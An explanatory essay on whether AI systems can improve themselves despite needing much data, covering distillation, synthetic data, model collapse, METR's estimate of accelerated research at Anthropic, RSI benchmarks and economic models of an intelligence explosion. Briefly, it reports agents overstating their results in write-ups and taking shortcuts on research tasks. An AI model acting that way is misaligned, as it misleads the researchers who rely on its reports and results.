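If an image classifier has 1,000 categories, a label picks out one of them, so it carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information. A trained classifier used as a teacher gives every category a probability, and the small probabilities contain a lot of what it has learned. As Hinton, Vinyals and Dean explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake one for a carrot. The label "BMW" doesn't include this difference. Of the teacher's 1,000 probabilities, 999 can vary independently. If each added just one bit, the teacher's output would carry about 100 times as much information as the label.

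The smallest probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the network's raw scores, z, by a number called the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and less than 0.01%. At a temperature of 5, they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can easily learn that garbage truck is a better wrong answer than carrot.

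The student then trains to reduce this loss:

−T² Σ t ln s − w ln s*

For each category, t is the teacher's probability and s is the student's, both at temperature T. The first term is smallest when these probabilities match. In the second term, s* is the student's ordinary probability for the correct label, and w is a weight that worked best when fairly small. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

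Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave "3" for other digits. At first, the student guessed 3 too rarely. After the researchers corrected for this with a single adjustment, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one. (They chose the size of the adjustment using the test images, which flatters the result a little.)

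### Eight problems instead of 17,000

With language models, the student often learns from its own attempts, in a method called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training reduces the difference between the two, which the following formula measures at each token:

Σ s ln(s/t)

In distillation, a teacher model gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a checker gives one score for a whole attempt. For example, the student might give "So" a probability of 90% and "Wait" 10%, while the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.23. If the student moves to 70% and 30%, it falls to 0.02.

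Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, measured how many problems distillation takes. Their student, a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests, and a teacher of the same size averaged 55.9%. Distillation on about 17,000 problems raised the student's average to 53.7%, and distillation on eight hard problems raised it to 53.6%. With a single problem, the student reached between 48.0% and 51.7%, depending on the problem.

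Some of the useful training problems were too hard for either the teacher or the student to solve. Reinforcement learning can't use these, because every attempt gets the same score. The teacher's feedback can still improve the student's reasoning, for instance by showing it where to write a word like "Alternatively" and reconsider. Hard problems seemed to work better mainly because they led to longer answers. When Hou and colleagues cut off all answers at the same length, a hard problem's advantage over an easy one fell from 3.9 percentage points to 0.5.

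However, the count of eight examples understates how much training the student received. In a standard training run, the student wrote about 143,000 answers of up to 7,168 tokens each, so the teacher may have given feedback on as many as a billion tokens. The student had also been through pretraining and an earlier round of distillation. The experiment shows that a student needs very few problems from people if a teacher can give extensive feedback on its answers.

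The choice of teacher and problems also matters. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) reports that training on four problems from one collection matched the mathematics score from training on 3,840 from another, and that whether mathematics or coding problems worked better could depend on the teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher was the least effective because it reasoned too differently from the student.

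### Passing a skill on

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proved that distillation can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch. Copying a trained model's weights works only if the new network has the same design as the old one. Distillation lets a network with a new design learn from the old one's outputs, so researchers can change the design without losing every skill the old model learned.

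In the earlier example, human experts needed almost three years to write enough examples for ten research skills. Once a system had learned those skills, it could write the examples for its successor in minutes. The successor would still need new examples for an eleventh skill. Premise 3 might therefore be true only the first time any system learns a skill.

Distillation does not normally take a student past its teacher. Hou and colleagues' student stopped just below its teacher's average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* that text written by a teacher can be several times as effective as ordinary text, but that the student's progress soon levels off near the teacher's ability.

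The same limit applies to companies that copy each other. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cited an Epoch AI estimate that models with downloadable weights were only four months behind the best closed ones. He thought they caught up so quickly because data drives most progress, and a company can collect data by sending questions to a rival's model, though it can't collect the rival's training settings or design improvements that way. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on its models' outputs without permission, according to Transformer.

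A four-month gap is weak evidence for Patel's explanation, since trailing companies also do their own research and read published papers. But if he is right, the gap shows how quickly a skill can spread once some model has it, not how quickly the leading company could advance with nobody to copy.

### Thinking longer, then learning the answer

A model can produce better training data for its successor by spending much more computing time than usual on each question. A filter keeps the better answers, and the next model trains to give them without the extra computation. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by training its network to imitate moves found by a slower search.

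Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem in a set of math problems, and makes the same mistake whenever it fails. If it tries a problem five times and takes the most common answer, it will be right 84% of the time. The next model might learn to give that answer on its first attempt. If it did, the most common of its own five answers would be right 97% of the time.

But for problems that the first model solves only 30% of the time, the same procedure lowers accuracy to 16% and then to 3%, because the most common answer is wrong. A checker would prevent this. In five attempts at one of these problems, the model has an 83% chance of answering correctly at least once, and the checker would keep only the correct answer. The loop therefore works best where someone or something can tell good answers from bad ones.

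Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea on text prediction, using extra models instead of extra thinking. They averaged the predictions of eight models with 300 million weights each, then distilled the result into a single model of that size. This student model kept 83% of the improvement and beat their estimate for an infinitely large single model trained on the same text with the same settings. In another test, a student did better than a single teacher with the same design, so a teacher's performance doesn't always limit its student's.

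The teacher can also have an advantage other than time. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes earlier methods in which a model acts as its own teacher and is given a correct answer only in that role. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a teacher assess each token of a student's answer twice, once with a prompt to think briefly and once with a prompt to think hard. The student then learns from the difference between the two assessments.

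The loop continues only if each new model also benefits from thinking longer. In the example, two rounds leave little to gain on the easier problems. Further progress would need harder problems and a way to check them, which the self-play systems for mathematics had difficulty with. Davidson's argument that creating data beyond expert level is harder than collecting expert data also applies here.

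### Whether a model's output holds anything new

A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to rule out any gain from synthetic data:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Anything a model produces using only the data people have collected can't contain more information about the world than that data does.

For some purposes, this objection is decisive. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 voters, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A model could study the answers and invent a million more, but the company would know no more about the election than before. According to Transformer, sceptics see a related catch-22 in real-world work: models don't understand messy situations well enough to write realistic data about them, and won't until they have trained on such data.

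Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the theorem doesn't account for limits on computing power. A learner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, but a real learner has to work them out and may benefit from an example in which someone has done so. Similarly, AlphaZero learned to play chess well with no outside information beyond the rules, which fit into a short program, but this took a great deal of computing and megabytes of weights.

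Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity called epiplexity to measure how much a learner with limited computing can get from data. A rough way to estimate it is to add up how far the loss on each new batch of data is above its final level. If the loss goes 5, 4, 3, 2, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If it stays at 5, the total is zero, because the model has learned nothing.

They tested this with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each grid was a row of 64 cells, either on or off, and each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, the results looked random and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling throughout training, so the data had much more structure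 to learn. All three rules were tiny programs that used the same amount of computing.

Computation can therefore produce useful training data, but also noise or trivial patterns. Checking helps separate the useful data from the rest. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and ten are correct, the full set is poor training data, but the ten that pass a proof checker may be very good. A laboratory test also adds information about the world, so the theorem no longer limits what the next model can learn.

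AI research depends less on experiments in the outside world than most fields do, because a training run is a computation. A company can test in a data center whether a new method lowers a model's loss.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse if each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect they called "model collapse". They started with a small language model trained on Wikipedia text and repeated the process for several generations. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors in response to a prompt about medieval church architecture.

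When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words, each model generates a million words for the next, and each model only reproduces the word frequencies in its training data. There is a 37% chance that the first model won't use the word, in which case no later model can use it. Over ten generations, the chance of losing the word is about 84%.

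This result became a popular argument that AI would run out of usable data, but it depends on throwing the original text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues studied the difference in another paper from 2024. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's data is added to everything before it, the error is at most this many times its original size:

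1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large in one case and about 1.6 times as large in the other. The same pattern appeared in small language models.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even when the original data is kept, a small, fixed share of bad synthetic data can eventually stop a larger dataset from improving the model. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that filtering the synthetic data can prevent this, even with an imperfect checker. Since companies can keep their old data and filter the new, model collapse gives them good reason to be careful with synthetic data but is weak evidence that AI progress will stop.

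### More text from the same documents

Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from synthetic text without a stronger teacher. Their method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, first finds pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it. A model pretrained on the documents then learns to write the second document of each pair from the first. Next, it writes new documents based on the whole collection. For instance, it wrote an essay on espresso machines from a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. Finally, a new model trains on both the real and the synthetic text.

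In the first experiment, the researchers had 10 billion tokens of real text and enough computing power to train on 200 billion. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with synthetic text raised this to 50.0%, while a model trained on 200 billion tokens of unrepeated real text scored 53.2%. The synthetic text recovered 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text, and the share was higher in larger experiments.

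| Model's weights | Real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Share of gain recovered | Synthetic documents with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 billion | 75 billion | 42% | 15.1% |
| 3 billion | 50 billion | 125 billion | 48% | 8.7% |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58% | 6.5% |

The last two percentages are less impressive than they look. The researchers didn't have a trillion tokens of different real text, so they took 482 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the synthetic runs had, and used them twice. The gains were also small, at 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. In predicting unseen web text, the larger experiments recovered only about a sixth and just under a third of the improvement. The method also wasn't entirely self-contained, because a separate model from Alibaba helped find the related documents.

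Still, the new models learned something from the same documents that repetition hadn't taught them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the transformer, which doesn't automatically connect what it learns from separate texts. The synthetic documents make some of these connections explicit, so extra computing partly compensates for inefficient learning without a change to the learning algorithm. As Byrnes argued about similar techniques, this is useful to a company with plenty of computing and little data, but it doesn't mean the machine learns like a person.

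Rewriting text can also make it easier to learn from. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reported in 2025 that models trained up to 7.7 times as fast on its rewritten web pages as on ordinary web data. It also found that training on summaries of web pages worked nearly as well as training on a much more expensive set of model-written texts, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from a teacher's knowledge.

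### Data with no human author

All these methods start from human writing, unlike the changing grid patterns mentioned earlier, which improved later learning from text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, made those patterns with a 12-by-12 grid whose cells each had one of ten states. For each sequence, a tiny neural network with random weights determined how the cells changed. The language model had to work out this hidden rule to predict what came next. The researchers discarded any sequence that a standard compression program could shrink to half its size or less, since it would be too predictable.

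The largest model, with 3 billion weights, needed 98 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain loss without the patterns. After training on a small amount of pattern data, which no person had written, it needed only about 61 billion to reach the same loss.

After this training, a model had 22 times as many attention heads that could match earlier sequences as a network with random weights, which may help explain how it finds rules in its context. But the improvement on reasoning tests was modest. On a set of school math problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. More patterns didn't always help. With ten possible states per cell, the benefit peaked and then levelled off, and the best type of pattern differed between code and web text. Lee and colleagues hope to replace most human text eventually, but their models still needed billions of tokens of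 it.

This half of Premise 3 is false for skills that a model already has, since the next model can learn them at the speed of a computer. It is partly false for new skills, because more computation can improve on existing data, especially if a program can check the results. It still holds for facts that nobody has recorded and that can't be inferred from the data. In AI research, the missing facts are often experimental results, so the pace depends on how many experiments a company can run and how well its AI systems choose them.

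## How far AI speeds up AI research, and whether the gains compound

By late 2026, sample-inefficient AI systems were doing much of the work of building their own successors. This counts against Premise 4, which holds that such systems can't learn the skills needed for that work because there are few examples of good research. Company records and independent tests both provide evidence on Premise 4, but there is less direct evidence on Premise 5, which holds that these systems can't soon fix their own sample inefficiency.

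### Shares and speed-ups

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%. Anthropic also estimates that Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

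These shares don't tell us how much faster the research goes. If AI takes over a fraction p of the working time and does that part s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code took up 40% of a researcher's week and AI made it ten times as fast, the researcher would get through a week's work 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times, because the other 60% of the week would still go on choosing experiments, waiting for results and talking to colleagues. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

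The AI share can also rise because AI writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The securities filing puts the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may have been measured slightly differently, but it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months.

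Another approach is to ask the staff, and some at Anthropic say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But in May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### METR's measurement

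To measure the speed-up, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

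The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests.

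*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though it accepts free use of AI companies' models.

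In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the tests behind such an index contain only questions with checkable answers, which are also what companies train their models on. Scores could therefore start rising twice as fast while judgment and other skills that are hard to score improve no faster than before. This is a fair limit on what METR measured, but it matters less for AI research, since so much of that work is programming.

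Two years of progress in one is just short of rapid self-improvement as defined here, which requires several. It does meet the standard for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, which is at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met this standard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

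### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on the quality of the software. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

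Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to:

√(labor × computing for experiments)

A company then needs nine times the labor to triple output on the same computers. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates an initial speed-up of 4 to 9 times for the researchers. The figure may be about 10 by now, close to what the staff report, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

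This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling output would take only 4.8 times the labor. In either case, a large speed-up in people's work produces a smaller one in the company's output.

### Research without people

At Anthropic, people still choose most of the projects. Several tests in 2026 asked what AI agents could do without them.

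Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first trial. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the SDPO paper. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

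Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to SDPO. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a case where humans succeeded, and most people who spent a few days looking for a new training method wouldn't find one as good.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took its questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each paper's main question, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers is a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach, but graders who have spent months on a question are likely to notice a weak answer.

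The broadest test is RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in December. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to making models run more cheaply. Each task starts with a working solution. The agent has up to 12 hours on a high-end GPU, or the equivalent, to improve it, and a hidden test then measures the result:

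score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, closing 71% of the gap. An agent whose solution does worse than the starting one gets a negative score.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

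The scores can understate progress, because the result counted as best is sometimes unattainable. Suppose a pretraining task starts from a loss of 3 and counts zero as the best result. Even a perfect predictor of text might have a loss of 1.8 and score only 40%. A score of 6.2% would then be about 16% of the highest achievable score. Yi and Gosai give no scores for human researchers, who might also close much less than half of the gap in 12 GPU-hours.

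### Why the agents fail

One explanation is that models need many examples to learn. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, so a model has few examples from which to learn when to give up. A graduate student might learn this from two or three failed projects. This explanation fits the results of the test with unpublished papers. Salvaggio quotes the researchers as saying that agents couldn't work out what evidence would settle the question, or recognize that an approach had failed and start over.

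But the failures on RSI Bench have other possible causes. Yi and Gosai found that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. A model might learn to take shortcuts from training that rewards anything a checker accepts, and more examples of the same kind would make this worse. The agents also made real progress on computing infrastructure and the later stages of training, but hardly any on pretraining. An agent can time code in seconds, while a pretraining experiment may take an hour even for a small model. At that rate, 12 GPU-hours allow about a dozen experiments, and an agent that needs hundreds of trials to find a good idea will run out of GPU time first. This would also be a kind of sample inefficiency, but a company can partly overcome it with more computers.

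The results for models that already knew about SDPO suggest that a missing idea wasn't the whole problem. There is also some evidence that models can learn research taste. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Judging a single idea may be easier for AI systems than managing a project over several days.

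A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the full records of 100 research projects and another copy on 10,000, then compare their decisions on new projects. If the second copy made much better decisions, a shortage of examples would be a good explanation for poor research decisions. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

The results are changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7% on RSI Bench, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

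Premise 4 is false for AI research as a whole, because data-hungry systems learned enough of it to speed up a leading company's progress, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The premise may still be true for choosing questions and knowing when to abandon an approach, where agents did badly and good examples are scarce. People can supply those skills for now, so the agents' weakness doesn't prevent a speed-up, but it could limit how far the speed-up compounds.

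### When progress accelerates

Benthall's equation left open how steeply the difficulty of improvement rises. Economists now try to estimate this from data, using a number called r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work a finished model does per unit of computing, which is different from sample efficiency.

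Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same computers do research twice as fast. If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

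2^(1/r) / 2

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is less than 1, each takes more.

Tadepalli estimates r from recent history. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, mainly judging by how much less computing open models need to reach a fixed score on science questions. Research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is:

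r = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 0.45, each doubling takes about 2.3 times as long as the last. At 1.07, each takes 4% less time than the last, and at 2.52, 34% less. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling | r = 0.45 | r = 1.07 | r = 2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
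| 3 | 65 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 356 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 24,600 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

In the left-hand column, the tenth doubling takes about 2,000 years. In the right-hand column, it takes just over a week.

At an r of 1.07, however, the rate at which efficiency doubles would take about 15 years to triple. At 2.52, it would take about two years. So the central estimate, taken alone, implies that progress would accelerate, but rather slowly.

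These times depend heavily on the starting pace. When AI first takes over all the research, a company might suddenly have the equivalent of many more researchers. If that cut the first doubling from twelve months to three, every number in the table would fall by three-quarters. Ten doublings at an r of 1.07 would then take about two years instead of eight. That would be rapid self-improvement, but mainly because of the one-off jump and only slightly because of compounding.

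Chan and colleagues give a faster forecast. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and calculate that after full automation the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about 18 months. In the simple model above, this would require efficiency to double every two to six months at the start. They assume r stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

Other estimates of r in Tadepalli's comparison include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. They are also calculated as if growth in research staff produced progress that may have depended on much larger computers or better data. If so, adding AI researchers without also adding computing power or improving the data would achieve less than r implies.

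### Tasks that only people can do

The calculation also assumed that AI could do every research task, so Premise 4 is relevant again here. If people still have to do some of the tasks, making AI more efficient eventually only adds automated researchers that have to wait for people. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency grows fast enough and the share of the work that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

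To estimate how fast the share of research that only people can do shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% success. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%.

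On this evidence, automation is fast enough. Its equivalent of r is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). In 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect only the spread of published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

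The weak point is the assumption that a task is hard for AI only because it takes people a long time. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide to abandon a project, but agents got this sort of decision wrong. If AI remained unable to do a few short tasks, longer time horizons wouldn't solve that problem.

Suppose 10% of research tasks stay human-only. If other work can't make up for a shortage of them, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. But if extra work on other tasks can partly make up for the shortage, the limit rises to about 370 times under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task substitutes for another. So even if a missing skill limits progress, a company could speed up enormously before reaching that limit.

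*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the gain today is 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive (1.09¹⁰), but sustaining acceleration would require about four times (1.15¹⁰).

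The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. Cunningham and colleagues published it in September, before METR's assessment, and thought the true figure was rising. The 9% suggests that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining but might be close.

### When computing sets the pace

The discussion so far has considered only the number and speed of researchers. But an idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, and tests need computers. Suppose a company's researchers can design 1,000 experiments a week and its computers can run 2,000. If AI doubles the researchers' output, the pace of research will double. Multiplying their output by another thousand will then add nothing, because the computers will already be running as many experiments as they can.

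If the computing power available for experiments is fixed and nothing can replace it, research continues at a constant rate. Each doubling of efficiency still needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as long. That factor is greater than 1 for every positive r, so progress always slows down. Davidson's argument that data problems would leave acceleration intact doesn't apply here, because it assumes that those problems lengthen every doubling by the same factor.

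Cotra's assumption, that labor and experiments matter equally, falls in between. Under that assumption, doubling the labor speeds up research by a factor of only √2 (about 1.41), and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2. The table shows how long each doubling takes relative to the one before.

| r | Labor sets the pace | Labor and fixed computing matter equally | Fixed computing sets the pace |
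|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | 3.30 | 4.67 |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.32 |

Only three of the nine cases accelerate. But the entire right-hand column depends on whether better software can substitute for more computers, which it probably can to some extent. If a new method lets a company train a test model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many tests on the same machines.

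Small experiments may stop being informative, which could keep the gains from compounding. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but is possible if researchers can keep learning from small models. They describe the evidence as mixed and note that people already make some successful predictions from very small experiments.

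Time can also be an input that nothing replaces. The largest training runs take three months or more, which allows at most four a year. A company could get around this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding faster ways to train new ones, but nobody knows how much either would help.

These models hold computing power fixed to show what software could do alone. But AI companies keep buying more computing power, so progress can continue at a good pace even where the table shows it slowing.

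### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects losses like these at every stage. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI is improving itself but expects progress to be more linear than explosive.

One reason is that the work AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss on one test, but the best researchers combine many changes that work together without damaging anything else. Lambert thinks the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

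He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher with three or four gets a lot more done, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to suggest the same things, so the ten-thousandth copy may add very little. Finally, people decide who gets the computers, and no company is likely to give an AI system full control of billions of dollars' worth of them.

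Lambert's argument would be much the same if models needed as little data as people do. It also fits much of what happened later in the year. The agents did well at engineering and badly at open-ended research, and Cotra estimated that doubling Anthropic's progress took about ten times the labor.

METR's result, a single doubling, fits both the start of an explosion and a one-time move to a faster, steady pace. The two would look different only if the pace doubled again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Lambert's view, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

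### Data, and whether AI can reduce the need for it

Data can limit progress, just as computing can. Larger computers don't reduce the part of a model's loss that comes from limited training text. By the Chinchilla formula, halving this part requires about 12 times as much text, or a training method that learns as much from one token as today's methods learn from 12.

Better sample efficiency therefore substitutes for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most past improvements in algorithms saved data. If so, a shortage of text need not stop progress. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, unless other data makes up the difference. How much such a shortage would matter depends largely on Premise 5.

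There seems to be no published case of an AI system finding, by itself, a method that greatly reduces the number of examples a model needs. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's test, in which the best model got 15% of the way to inventing a method as good as SDPO, which lets a model learn more from its own mistakes. Matching SDPO would have been a small step towards solving the problem of models needing so much data. Agents did worst on RSI Bench in pretraining, where a solution would help most.

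Smaller gains may already be common. Lambert describes a popular tool, autoresearch, that lets agents repeatedly change a training program to lower a small model's loss. If the amount of text stays the same, a lower loss means better sample efficiency. Under the Chinchilla formula, cutting the data part of the loss by 10% is equivalent to training on about 46% more text. But if computing time is limited instead of text, the agent may have lowered the loss just by making the code run faster, which fits more training into the same time.

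The overall record of progress is ambiguous in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. This shows how much training methods can improve in seven years, but not how much of the saving came from using fewer training examples or how much AI contributed.

Premise 5 has therefore held so far, but this is weak evidence that it will continue to hold. Sample efficiency is unusually easy to measure, because an agent can train two small models on the same text and compare their loss on text that neither has seen. But the agent can't easily check whether an improvement will still work in a model thousands of times larger.

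Premise 5 also seemed to distinguish between AI systems improving themselves and people improving them. That distinction is now hard to draw at a company where people choose the questions and AI writes nearly all the code.
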